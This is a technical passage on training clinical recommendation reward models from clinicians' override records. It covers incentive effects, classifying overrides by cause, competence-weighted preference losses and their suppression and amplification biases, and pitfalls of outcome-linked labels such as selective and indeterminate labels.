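Molitor's method also works on an override record that covers several sites, provided the software gives each expert a permanent identifier. For each expert who changes sites, the developer divides the change in that expert's own rate by the difference between the two sites' rates, which exclude the expert's own cases. If a clinician moves from a site that refers 62% of similar patients to one that refers 27%, and her own rate falls from 60% to 37%, the result is 23/35, or about 0.66.

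A single mover gives a very imprecise estimate. With 50 cases before the move and 50 after, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 0.1 to 1.2, even if the sites' own rates are known exactly. Ten such movers would narrow it to between 0.5 and 0.8. Few developers will have close to the 3,089 movers that Molitor had, but they may have experts who work at two sites in the same month. Most of the physicians in Van Parys's (2016) *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* worked in more than one emergency department. Comparing their decisions across sites in the same period avoids mistaking a personal change over time for an effect of the site.

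A quick shift towards the new site's rate after a clinician moves is evidence of local influence. To link the shift to pay, the developer needs to compare clinicians whose contract changes with the move and clinicians whose contract stays the same. If both groups adjust equally, staffing or custom is a better explanation. Averaging over moves to higher-rate and lower-rate sites can also hide a habit that clinicians pick up easily but drop slowly. In Molitor's study, cardiologists responded more when they moved to a hospital with a higher catheterisation rate than when they moved to one with a lower rate.

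The main rival explanation is that people choose sites that suit them. Van Parys studied 8.5 million visits for minor injuries in Florida, where patients don't choose their emergency physician. High-cost physicians who stayed in emergency medicine became more likely to work in high-cost departments as they gained experience. A site can therefore have a high rate because of whom it attracts, without changing anyone's behaviour. Checking movers' decisions before they leave, as Molitor did, will reveal some of this sorting, but it will miss clinicians who have already decided to practise differently and pick a job that allows it.

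A shift also does not show which site treats patients better. To learn that, a developer would need to relate differences in practice to patients' outcomes. *Go your own way?* does this for coronary catheterisations in Swedish hospitals from 2004 to 2015, using a method like Molitor's.

### Similar cases under different contracts

Many developers will have neither a payment change nor enough movers, but they can still compare how clinicians under different contracts handle similar patients. The record must include the contract, the options available at the time and enough medical detail to find comparable cases. It helps if a rota assigns patients to clinicians, as in an emergency department, because sicker patients are then less likely to end up with particular clinicians.

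Deciding which patients are similar is hard because the diagnoses in the record may depend on the institution. A clinic that runs more tests will find more disease, so its patients will look sicker in the record. For this reason, Molitor adjusted regional rates only for age, race, sex and whether the heart attack was the patient's first. When Badinski and colleagues added 21 chronic conditions to their model, the physicians' share barely changed, but the patients' share rose noticeably and the environment's fell. The conditions may have captured real differences in health, or adjusting for them may have removed part of the environment's influence. A developer should run the comparison with and without the diagnoses and, if the results differ greatly, look at how each site makes its diagnoses.

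Cases with an obvious right answer provide a useful check, because an incentive should have most influence where the medical choice is close. Guidelines generally support early catheterisation when an artery is completely blocked, but leave more room for judgement when the blockage is partial. Molitor found that cardiologists' response to a new region was 0.13 smaller for heart attacks that he classified as complete blockages, although the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant when he compared hospitals. If referral rates differ between contracts mainly in borderline heart-failure cases, the pattern is consistent with an incentive. If they differ just as much for patients who plainly need a cardiologist, the developer should first look for a shortage of cardiologists or an error in the data.

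Even a clear difference in borderline cases could have causes other than payment. Clinicians at one site may be less experienced, and separating their skill from their preferences takes further work. Patients at one site may be harder to monitor because they live further away. The comparison is most convincing when several sites under each contract show the same pattern, since any two clinics differ in many ways besides payment.

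### One clinician's patients under two payers

Comparing patients of the same clinician, some under fee-for-service and others under an outcome-based contract, removes these differences because the clinic, staff and training are identical. However, the comparison also misses any influence that payment has through the clinic, staff or training.

A simple model makes the problem clear. Let m be the share of a clinic's patients under fee-for-service, and let c be 1 if the current patient is one of them and 0 otherwise. Suppose that

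log-odds of referral = v + γm + δc

Here v depends on the patient's condition, γ is the influence of the clinic's overall payment mix, and δ is the influence of this patient's own contract. A comparison within one clinician's list measures only δ, because v and m are the same for both patients.

With v = −1, γ = 1.4 and δ = 0.1, a clinic with only outcome-based contracts refers 27% of these patients, and a clinic with only fee-for-service refers 62%. At a clinic with half of each, the clinician refers 43% of patients under outcome-based contracts and 45% of those under fee-for-service. A developer who saw only the third clinic might conclude that payment hardly matters, even though referral rates at the other two differ by 35 percentage points.

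Singh and colleagues argue that payment works through the organisation, not patient by patient, and therefore recommend comparing organisations. In this model, their view means that γ is large and δ is close to zero. But they offer no measurements, and earlier in the same paper they list as an advantage of their data that the same clinician will rationally prefer different actions for the same condition under different contracts. Both statements can be true only if clinicians have such preferences and don't act on them.

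The evidence from other studies is indirect but mostly favours a large role for the organisation. The cardiologists in Molitor's study changed their behaviour when they changed regions, although their patients had the same kind of insurance throughout. In the study by Weng and colleagues, internists' answers to exam questions varied with where they worked, even though no fee was attached. Neither finding is easy to explain if physicians respond only to the payment for the patient in front of them.

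The timing fits the theory less well. Singh and colleagues describe slow channels, including years of training, yet Molitor's cardiologists adjusted within a year, and those who moved late in their careers changed about as much as those who moved early. This would be expected if new arrivals used the protocols and staff already in place, but it doesn't suggest a gradual change in skills or beliefs. However, Badinski and colleagues, who studied physicians of all kinds, found that older movers took longer to adjust.

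Clinicians within an organisation also practise differently. In Van Parys's study of emergency departments, physicians at the 75th percentile of spending spent 20% more on minor injuries than those at the 25th in the same departments. Individual physicians may therefore respond differently to payment, but the variation doesn't show that any of them treats patients differently by payer. Clemens and Gottlieb's result doesn't show this either, because a higher Medicare fee could change how a physician treats Medicare patients alone or how the whole practice works. A direct test would follow clinicians who see patients under both contracts while the clinic's mix of contracts changes, and check whether referrals rise for all patients or only for those whose contract changed.

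A comparison of patients on one clinician's list is more informative when it shows a difference than when it shows none. But a difference may reflect what patients can afford rather than revenue for the clinic. If one patient's insurer covers an SGLT2 inhibitor and another's leaves them with a bill they can't pay, a clinician who prescribes it only to the first patient may be serving both well. The developer needs coverage and out-of-pocket costs in the record to distinguish the two explanations.

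### Stated reasons and written cases

The easiest evidence to collect is the reason clinicians give for an override. Singh and colleagues suggest one- or two-click options such as "patient preference" or "institutional protocol", and call the answers a direct but noisy label. The developer needs the menu each clinician saw, the reason chosen and the medical record at that moment. An incentive is more likely to have influenced the overrides if clinicians choose "institutional protocol" for many referrals at fee-for-service sites and few elsewhere, or if they cite a medical obstacle that the record contradicts, such as poor kidney function in a patient with normal test results.

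A busy clinician may click the first reason on the menu, and one who worries about lawsuits may choose the reason that looks safest in court. If the record is out of date, a reason that seems to contradict it may come from something the patient mentioned during the visit. And a clinician who follows a practice pattern in good faith will give a medical reason for it. So honest answers can reveal an incentive but can't rule one out.

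Written cases solve part of this problem. If clinicians at every site receive the same descriptions of patients, differences in their answers can't come from differences in the patients, so Cutler and colleagues and Weng and colleagues did not need the usual adjustments for illness. A developer could also vary the setting, for instance by describing the same heart-failure patient once at a clinic with a pharmacist to monitor the drug and once at a clinic without one. Clinicians who refer the patient only when there is no pharmacist are responding to resources. Those who refer in both cases may lack the skill to start the drug, disagree with the guideline or follow a local habit, and the developer would have to ask them why.

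## Sorting overrides and weighting the experts

A clinician may override a recommendation because it is wrong for the patient, because the system lacks a fact about the patient, or because there is no time to act on it. Only the first is a reason to change the reward model. Singh and colleagues therefore sort overrides by cause before training on them and give the most weight to the clinicians who seem most skilled.

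### What to record

Singh and colleagues record seven items for every recommendation: the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action the clinician took, the clinician's identity, the context, and a later outcome such as blood pressure after 30 days. The outcome is known long after the other items, so the software needs a lasting link between the override and the patient's medical record.

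The stored state should be a copy of what the system had when it made the recommendation. Suppose a clinician phones the laboratory, learns that a patient's kidneys are failing and rejects the drug the system recommended. The result reaches the chart an hour later. If the developer rebuilds the case from the chart, it will look as if the system had the result all along and the clinician merely disagreed.

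Software should also track what happens after an acceptance. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who seemed to heed a medication alert later prescribed the same thing again. The study counted an acceptance as an override if the identical prescription for the same patient followed within 48 hours. Software that recorded only the first click would have counted these cases as agreement.

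Singh and colleagues think even ten seconds of extra input per recommendation is too much for a busy clinic, so they want all this recorded in one or two clicks. They roughly estimate that 50 clinicians would produce 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months, far too many to sort by hand.

### Five categories of override

Singh and colleagues distinguish five causes, each of which should change a different part of the system. The examples are theirs.

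| Category | Why the clinician overrides | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Has information that the system lacks | The patient admits to skipping a medicine | The description of the patient |
| Judgment | Has the same information and disagrees | An experienced internist rejects the heart drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The reward model |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | No time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing; discard the record |
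| Protocol | Follows an institutional rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The context |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient | The estimate of the clinician's competence |

None of the categories covers incentives. A clinician may refer heart-failure patients because his fee-for-service clinic has always done so. He has the same information as the system and sincerely disagrees with it, so his override counts as judgment, the one category that updates the reward model at full strength. Sorting removes the influences that clinicians can name, such as a rule or a staff shortage, but not practice patterns like this one.

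Clinicians don't usually say which category applies, so Singh and colleagues propose a classifier that infers it from four clues. The first is the action the clinician chose instead. Another drug of the same class suggests context or judgment, while a completely different route suggests protocol or capability. The second is the clinician's history, because someone who overrides every recommendation in one area may lack skill there. The third is how other clinicians respond. If 85% of highly skilled colleagues accept what this clinician rejects, capability becomes more likely. The fourth is any reason the clinician gave.

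Referring a patient instead of prescribing a drug is a completely different route, so the first clue suggests protocol or capability even when the expert had a good medical reason. The comparison with colleagues can correct this, but only where skilled colleagues disagree about what to do. In a clinic where everybody refers, the comparison points to judgment, so the shared habit gets full weight.

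The classifier gives each category a probability. Judgment gets full weight in training the reward model, workflow gets none, and capability gets a reduced weight, for which Singh and colleagues suggest no value. If a developer sets it at 0.2, an override that is 50% likely to be judgment, 30% capability and 20% workflow counts for 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.56 of a full override. Labelling a sound objection as lack of skill suppresses a useful correction, while the opposite mistake teaches the model to avoid difficult treatments.

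The classifier also needs the reward model and the competence estimates as inputs, and both depend on the classifier. Singh and colleagues acknowledge they haven't established whether the three converge. They suggest updating the classifier less often than the other two, and starting it from stated reasons and hand-labelled examples.

### Studies of override reasons

The evidence on stated reasons is not encouraging. Most of it comes from medication alerts, which warn a prescriber about an order instead of proposing a treatment. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Prescribers chose no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, so about four in five records contain no information about the cause. They typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5%,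 and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter.

Even informative reasons can be hard to assign to a category. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Prescribers most often chose the reason "will monitor as recommended", at 44%. A clinician who picks this may have judged the risk small, or may have wanted the quickest way past the alert. Prescribers chose "other" 98 times but explained it in only 18 of those cases. Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate, often because the combination of drugs could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

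*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug interactions alone it ranged from 0% to 95%, and two studies of intensive care in overlapping months of 2016 found 0% and 82%. With this much variation, a developer can't assume that one hospital's figure applies to another. The alerts, the prescribers or the reviewers' criteria may have differed.

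Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.79 and 0.97. But they were judging whether an override was acceptable under criteria fixed in advance, which is easier than working out why the clinician overrode the alert. Two reviewers can agree that a referral was unnecessary without knowing whether the clinician made it out of fear, out of habit or because there was no pharmacist.

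The number of overrides isn't much of a guide to skill either. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 289 overrides of kidney-related alerts and considered only 85 appropriate. Prescribers who overrode most often did only slightly worse than the others.

A developer who wants to use the five categories should therefore test the classifier first. One way is to interview clinicians about a random sample of overrides, within a day or two of each override, and compare their explanations with the classifier's labels. This would show how often the classifier confuses a lack of skill with a medical objection. Like stated reasons, interviews wouldn't reveal a practice pattern that clinicians follow in good faith.

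### The competence-weighted loss

The second part of the method is the weighting of experts. Singh and colleagues give each clinician a competence κ between 0 and 1, which they call capability. They estimate it separately for each clinical area, such as heart-failure drugs, and let it change over time. The competence weight is

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

where β₀ is the weight of a clinician with no skill and β₁ determines how much skill adds.

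The weight enters the training formula twice. It first appears inside the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative a′ to the recommendation r:

P(a′ over r) = σ(β(κ)[R(a′) − R(r)])

A small weight keeps this probability close to 0.5, so the model expects unskilled clinicians to choose more erratically. The weight then also multiplies each record's contribution to the total that training maximises:

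Total = Σ β(κ) log P(recorded response)

Competence and reward are both unknown, so the developer estimates them in turn:

1. Give each clinician a starting κ based on credentials, experience and specialty.
2. Hold every κ fixed and find the reward scores that maximise the total.
3. Hold the scores fixed and re-estimate each κ. It rises if the scores predict the clinician's responses well and falls if they don't.
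4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Singh and colleagues suggest updating the competence estimates every week, the reward model every month and both together every quarter. They aim to prevent suppression bias, in which a system stops recommending a correct but difficult treatment because many of the clinicians who override it lack the skill to carry it out.

### Fifteen skilled clinicians against thirty-five

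In their illustration, 35 of 50 clinicians (70%) have a competence of about 0.2 and override the heart-failure drug. Suppose that these 35 refer the patient, that the other 15 have a competence of 0.9 and start the drug, and that the drug is better for the patient. Without weights, the 35 referrals outnumber the 15 choices of the drug, so d, the drug's score minus the referral's, is negative and the system recommends referral.

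With β₀ = 0.5 and β₁ = 1, the weights are 0.7 for the less skilled group and 1.4 for the skilled one. Training starts at d = 0, where each choice pulls d towards its own side in proportion to β², with one factor of β from inside the probability and the other from the multiplier. The pull is 15 × 1.4² = 29.4 towards the drug and 35 × 0.7² = 17.2 towards referral. Because the total has a single peak, d ends up on the side with the stronger pull at zero, which is the drug, and training stops at about d = 0.48.

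With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.5, the weights are 1.1 and 1.45. Referral now wins 42.4 to 31.5. Each skilled clinician still counts for more, but there are too few of them to outweigh the others.

The 15 win only if their weight is at least 1.53 times that of the 35, since 1.53² is about 35/15. With these competences, β₁ has to be at least 0.89 times β₀. Singh and colleagues give no values for β₀ or β₁, so their claim that the framework is "robust to suppression bias by construction" holds only for some choices of the two. If a developer applied the weight as a multiplier but left it out of the probability, the 15 would need a ratio of 2.33, and even the first setting would favour referral, by 24.5 to 21.

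The result also depends on accurate competence estimates. In the first setting, referral wins if the developer overestimates the less skilled group's competence, putting it above about 0.42.

Now suppose the groups are reversed, but the drug is still better for the patient. The 15 skilled clinicians trained in a fee-for-service hospital and refer out of habit, while the 35 less skilled ones follow the guideline and start the drug.

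| β₀ and β₁ | Who starts the drug | Pull towards drug | Pull towards referral | System recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 15 skilled | 29.4 | 17.2 | Drug |
| 1 and 0.5 | 15 skilled | 31.5 | 42.4 | Referral |
| 0.5 and 1 | 35 less skilled | 17.2 | 29.4 | Referral |
| 1 and 0.5 | 35 less skilled | 42.4 | 31.5 | Drug |

The setting that prevented suppression bias now turns a correct majority into a wrong recommendation. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias and list it among the failures their design doesn't prevent. Weights that let 15 clinicians outvote 35 do so whether the 15 are right or wrong, so no choice of β₀ and β₁ gives the correct answer in both cases. To set them well, the developer must already know whether the skilled clinicians' choices reflect knowledge or habit.

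The reversed case is plausible. Singh and colleagues describe a board-certified, experienced clinician who could easily start the drug but refers the patient instead because her fee-for-service organisation trained her to. If the developer sets starting competence by credentials, she will have one of the highest weights in the record.

### Avoidance is different from random error

The formula also misrepresents how a lack of skill affects clinicians' choices. If the drug is better, its score is higher, and the probability of choosing it is above 0.5 for any positive weight. An unskilled clinician should then override it no more than half the time. But in Singh and colleagues' illustration, the override rate is 15% among experienced internists and 80% among early-career nurse practitioners. Even if overriding is right in 15% of cases, erratic choices in the rest would give a rate of at most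 57.5%, so a group that overrides 80% of the time is avoiding the drug.

A developer could represent avoidance with an offset, a number added to the score gap for each group of clinicians. In log-odds, the internists favour the drug by 1.73 and the early-career nurses favour referral by 1.39. With the internists as the reference group, the drug is ahead by 1.73 and the nurses have an offset of 3.12 towards referral. With the nurses as the reference group, referral is ahead by 1.39 and the internists have an offset of 3.12 towards the drug. Both versions fit the overrides equally well, so the developer has to choose between them using other evidence, such as drug trials. The choice is at least explicit, and others can dispute it.

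A clinician's skill can also affect which action is better. If a clinician can't adjust the dose safely, referral may be the right choice for that clinician's patient today. Singh and colleagues would keep recommending the drug but add support, such as the relevant test results, a dosing plan and a date for the next blood test. This makes sense if the support works. Until someone has tested the support, a reward model that ignores who will carry out a treatment may recommend that treatment to a clinician who can't provide it safely.

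### When competence means agreement

Step 3 of the procedure measures competence by how well the current reward model predicts a clinician's responses. The model in turn depends on which clinicians count as competent. If the model has learned a habit that many clinicians share, those who follow the habit will appear more competent than those who don't.

The original example, with 15 skilled clinicians who start the drug, shows how quickly this can happen. If β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 1 and everybody starts at a competence κ of 0.5, everybody has a weight of 1. The first fit puts referral ahead by 0.85, since 35 clinicians refer and 15 don't. If each clinician makes the same choice for every such patient, re-estimation pushes κ to 1 for those who refer and to 0 for those who start the drug. In the next fit, referral wins by 78.8 to 3.8 and its lead grows to about 2.2. The most skilled clinicians now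 have the lowest possible competence score, and further rounds won't change it.

Starting from the true competences of 0.9 and 0.2 gives the opposite result. The drug leads by 0.48 after the first fit, re-estimation again rates the 15 as competent, and the lead grows to about 1.1. The same overrides support two stable answers, and the starting estimates determine which one the procedure reaches. Singh and colleagues recommend starting estimates that aren't very confident. But if the developer cautiously starts the two groups at 0.6 and 0.4, referral leads the first fit by 28.4 to 18.2 and the procedure settles on the wrong answer.

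Step 3 assigns high competence to clinicians who accept every recommendation, because the system always recommends the highest-scoring action and the reward model therefore predicts their responses almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues say their method can detect this problem only once outcomes have accumulated.

They also acknowledge the circularity and say that the reward model could settle on "any internally consistent fixed point", including one that reflects clinicians' collective bias, so they check the finished model against outcomes. Elsewhere they say that the competence estimates will approach the truth as the reward model does, but it is uncertain whether the reward model will approach the truth.

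Experiments with simulated experts show the same dependence on the majority. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model together with a trust value for each expert. If the value becomes negative, the method reverses that expert's preferences. The experts judged different pairs, much as clinicians see different patients. The method learned the correct ranking in all 200 runs when three experts were reliable and one consistently favoured the worse option, but never when only one was reliable and the other three favoured the worse option. The starting point mattered here too. When training began from large random scores instead of zero, success with three reliable experts fell to 36%.

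Real practice patterns are less extreme, since a clinician with a referral habit may be right about most other things. A single trust value per clinician would average the habit with those other judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes this limitation of models that describe each annotator by one number in every context. Estimating competence by clinical area, as Singh and colleagues do, helps only if the areas are narrow enough to separate the habit from the clinician's other work.

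The developer needs a measure of competence that doesn't depend on agreement with the model. Crowdsourcing platforms often test workers on questions with known answers. A developer could likewise give clinicians written cases with clear answers, or count how often they have started a drug without complications. People outside the institution should write the answers, because otherwise the test will reward local habits. Weng and colleagues' study of internists suggests that even an external exam isn't completely independent of practice patterns.

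### Other ways to model annotators' skill

Singh and colleagues believe they are the first to separate competence from preference in reward learning, though related methods are much older. Crowd-BT, from 2013, estimates item scores and workers' reliability together by assuming that each worker sometimes reports the reverse of the true preference. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin and colleagues learn a reward model, let each annotator's expertise vary with the situation, and choose the final model using trusted data. The trusted data provide an outside reference, which the alternating procedure lacks.

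Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compared several of these methods. Their own method works like the formula for P above, except that a worker's weight can be negative. On 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older, it ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions, which left less room for improvement. The advantage grew when Shejole and colleagues added workers who answered at random or in reverse. When there were few comparisons and no workers who answered in reverse, the methods that estimate competence did slightly worse than simpler ones, because they had too little data to estimate the extra parameters.

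Another approach treats poor annotators as people who sometimes guess. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) models each label as a mixture of the language model's prediction and a random guess, and learns how often each annotator guesses. This works even when only one person labels each item, as usually happens with patients. On three datasets with annotators of mixed quality, it beat the best alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average. Ghiasvand and colleagues built these training sets from the most and least accurate annotators, which favours the method. They also simulated annotators with systematic errors, but gave each annotator a different error, whereas a practice pattern leads many experts to make the same error.

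Some methods rely openly on consensus. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) infer a hidden true preference for each comparison from several annotators and score the annotators against it. They then give more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. They describe the hidden preference as a statistical summary that needn't be objectively correct. In a clinic where everyone refers, comparisons favoring referral would get the greatest weight. Disputed cases, which may be the only sign of the habit, could get as little as half that weight.

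*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assigns a reliability to each comparison rather than to each person. A value of 1 keeps the recorded preference, 0.5 makes it uninformative and 0 reverses it. The method depends on most comparisons being reliable. It could help with accidental clicks, but when most clinicians share a habit, the method would tend to discount or reverse the few choices that depart from that habit.

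Methods that estimate an expert's leaning separately from their consistency are better suited to learning incentives. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a set of mental healthcare questions annotated by clinicians, gives each annotator an offset and a slope. Its creators assume that most differences between experts are legitimate, so they don't count a lenient clinician as less skilled than a strict one. Merker and colleagues, who work with robot demonstrations, go further by estimating how carefully a person attended to each feature of the task. A clinical version could represent someone who always checks kidney function but pays little attention to the wait for a cardiologist.

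Two of the models that Shejole and colleagues compared come closest to representing an incentive. In FactorBT, a worker sometimes judges the items and sometimes responds to an irrelevant feature, such as an item's position on the screen. A developer could use the fee for a referral as that feature. BARP instead adds a personal bias for or against a group of items:

P(a over b) = σ(R(a) − R(b) + θ[g(a) − g(b)])

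Here g is 1 for items in the group and 0 for the rest, and θ is the evaluator's bias. If the group contains the actions that earn the clinic money, θg has the same role as the bonus λb in the earlier model of choice. BARP did little better than ordinary Bradley-Terry in Shejole and colleagues' comparison. However, the workers they added answered at random, in reverse or by screen position, so the comparison did not test how BARP handles an incentive.

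Both models require the developer to name the incentive and record it. They also need experts who respond to it differently, since choices alone can't reveal a bias that all the experts share.

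## Attaching outcomes to overrides

Patients' later health may reveal a habit the experts share, even when their choices can't. An outcome-linked label is an override record with the later outcome attached by the developer, such as whether a heart-failure patient was admitted to hospital within 90 days. Singh and colleagues describe the outcome as an objective signal that confirms or refutes the clinician's preference. This holds only if the outcome measures the patient's health rather than the institution's habits, and if the developer can work out how much of the outcome the decision caused.

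### Diagnoses, costs and pain

Much of what looks like an outcome in a medical record is another decision. A stroke is diagnosed only if the patient goes to hospital and a doctor suspects a stroke. In their 2017 paper, Mullainathan and Obermeyer predicted strokes from patients' demographics and earlier diagnoses. The strongest predictor was a previous stroke, with a coefficient of 0.302 in their logistic regression. Accidental injury was next at 0.285, and colon-cancer screening, benign breast lumps and sinusitis all ranked above a history of cardiovascular disease.

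Sinusitis probably predicts stroke diagnoses without causing strokes, because people who see a doctor about their sinuses or attend screening also go to hospital with mild stroke symptoms, while others stay at home and never get the diagnosis. Deaths enter the record either way. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the same variables to predict death within 30 days, the coefficient for injury fell almost to zero, and people who had been for screening died less often. The estimates are rough, though. Of the four odd predictors of stroke, only injury and breast lumps had coefficients clearly different from zero.

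Institutions also affect who gets a diagnosis. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that physicians in Florida missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. *A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage Using Administrative Data* adds women, Hispanic people, older people on Medicare and people in rural areas to the groups that are less likely to get a stroke diagnosis in time for treatment. Philip and Ozkaya could count missed strokes because a stroke can be inferred later, even if the first physician didn't recognise it. A developer can likewise define the outcome by what the record shows over the following weeks, though this will still miss people who never come back.

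Codes can also suggest an illness that a patient doesn't have. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) points out that a code for pneumonia may mean only that a doctor checked for it.

Hospitalisation for heart failure, the obvious outcome for the running example, has a milder form of this problem. Whether a breathless patient gets a bed depends partly on how many beds there are and who pays for them. A fee-for-service group that owns a hospital may admit patients whom another group would treat at home, which will make the second group's patients look healthier. Deaths are much harder to influence in this way, but they are rarer. If the better action cuts hospitalisations by a quarter, from 12% of patients to 9%, a developer needs about 1,600 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting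 a cut of a quarter in deaths, from 2% to 1.5%, with the same probability takes about 10,800 per group.

Cost is a convenient outcome because every insurer has it, but it can understate health need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that used predicted cost as a stand-in for health need when choosing patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less at the same level of illness, which made them look healthier than they were. *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine* (Mullainathan, 2021) reports that Black patients made up 18% of those the algorithm enrolled automatically, and would have made up 47% without the bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the evidence came from one algorithm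 at one academic medical centre, and that the researchers later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

Singh and colleagues include cost among the outcomes they would attach to heart-failure overrides, so their labels could have the same fault. They also include the time until the patient starts the recommended drugs. On that measure, starting the drugs today scores better than a referral by definition, whatever happens to the patient. This measure would be useful for studying delays, but not for deciding whether the recommendation was right.

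A better approach is to train the model on what patients report. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale that dates from the 1950s, and Black patients tend to report more pain than others with the same grade. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee or from damage that the grade misses. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from a long-running study of people who had knee arthritis or were at risk of it. They trained it to predict each patient's reported pain instead of the radiologist's grade. Its predictions accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9% for the radiologists' grades. The X-rays therefore showed signs of painful damage that the grades missed, and a network trained on those grades would probably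 have missed them too.

Reported pain is imperfect too, since it can depend on mood or on how physical someone's job is. The arthritis study also had data that clinics usually lack, because its participants had X-rays and answered questions about pain on a schedule, whether or not they had sought care. Obermeyer, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, suggests asking how one would get the data with unlimited money, and uses drug trials as the model. For heart failure, that might mean calling every patient 90 days after the recommendation with the same questions about breathlessness and hospital stays. A developer who can't afford to call everyone could call a random sample.

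### What happened when states graded surgeons

Even a sound outcome measure can become less reliable once people know they are being judged by it. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed cardiologists and heart surgeons in Pennsylvania. They found that 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients, and 63% of the surgeons said they were less willing to operate on such patients.

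People can exaggerate in surveys, but Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found a similar effect in Medicare records. Their 2003 paper, *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart-attack patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the reports began. Bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Defenders of the reports point out that New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell substantially, which may partly reflect better surgery, but that rate leaves out patients whom surgeons turned away. Dranove and colleagues could see the harm because they counted all heart-attack patients, whether or not they had surgery.

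A developer should likewise follow every patient for whom the system made the recommendation, including those who later left the clinic. Adjusting for illness isn't enough if the clinic also records how ill its patients are. A surgeon gets a better risk-adjusted score when patients are recorded as sicker, and Green and Wintfeld reported in 1995 that the recorded frequency of several risk factors rose sharply after New York's programme began.

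An outcome can also be too narrow. If a clinic's only outcome is blood pressure, a drug that lowers it so far that elderly patients faint and fall will look like a success.

### Patients whose outcome nobody can know

Sometimes the decision itself makes the outcome impossible to know. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied 2,676 patients whom doctors at one US hospital had resuscitated after cardiac arrest, to predict whether they would wake up and leave hospital alive. The record contained the answer for 1,026 patients. The other 1,650 died after families and doctors withdrew life support, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered.

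The researchers trained ten models that differed only in how they handled these 1,650 patients. One model left them out, for example, and another treated every withdrawal as correct. Several used estimates from a panel of 38 international experts. Three panel members had independently estimated each patient's chances, and these models used either the average of the three estimates or the most hopeful one.

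The ten models were almost equally accurate on patients with known outcomes. Given one patient who recovered and one who didn't, each model ranked them correctly about 92% or 93% of the time. But their predictions differed widely for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for withdrawing life support. The model that assumed past withdrawals were correct put 52% of these patients at or below that threshold, while the one that used the most hopeful expert put only 0.6% there. For 323 patients, at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%.

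Some models were more pessimistic than others, but that doesn't explain all the disagreement. The model trained on the most hopeful expert's labels gave one patient over a 70% chance of recovery, while a model that copied the outcome of the most similar known patient gave under 5%. For another patient, the two models' predictions were reversed. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that better methods for filling in the labels won't solve this, and that developers should predict something else that would still help doctors and families.

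Few overrides end in death, but the study still gives reason for caution about validating a reward model only on cases with known outcomes. Ten models could pass that test and still recommend different treatment for patients whose outcomes are unknown.

### When only one decision produces an outcome

The cardiac-arrest data are an extreme case of selective labels, which are outcomes observed only when the expert made a particular decision. A bank, for instance, learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it grants the loan. An override record has the same gap when the system recommends a test and the clinician declines it, because there is no test result to record.

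Suppose the system recommends a heart scan for 1,000 patients. Clinicians order it for 200 of them, and 60 of those scans (30%) show disease. The rate among the other 800 may be different, because the clinicians may have picked the 200 based on signs that nobody recorded, such as looking grey or short of breath. Without further information, anywhere from 0 to 800 of the unscanned patients could have the disease, so the rate in the whole group is between 6% and 86%.

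A common correction, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to scanned patients of a kind that rarely gets the scan. If clinicians scan one in ten patients of some kind, each one scanned counts as ten. This works only if every kind of patient has a realistic chance of a scan and clinicians' choices depend on nothing outside the record. A developer can check the first condition by looking for kinds of patient who never get a scan, but can't confirm the second from the data. Schoeffer and colleagues found that neither condition held for cardiac arrest. Doctors always withdrew treatment when the signs of brain damage were clear enough, and their decisions also depended on what families said.

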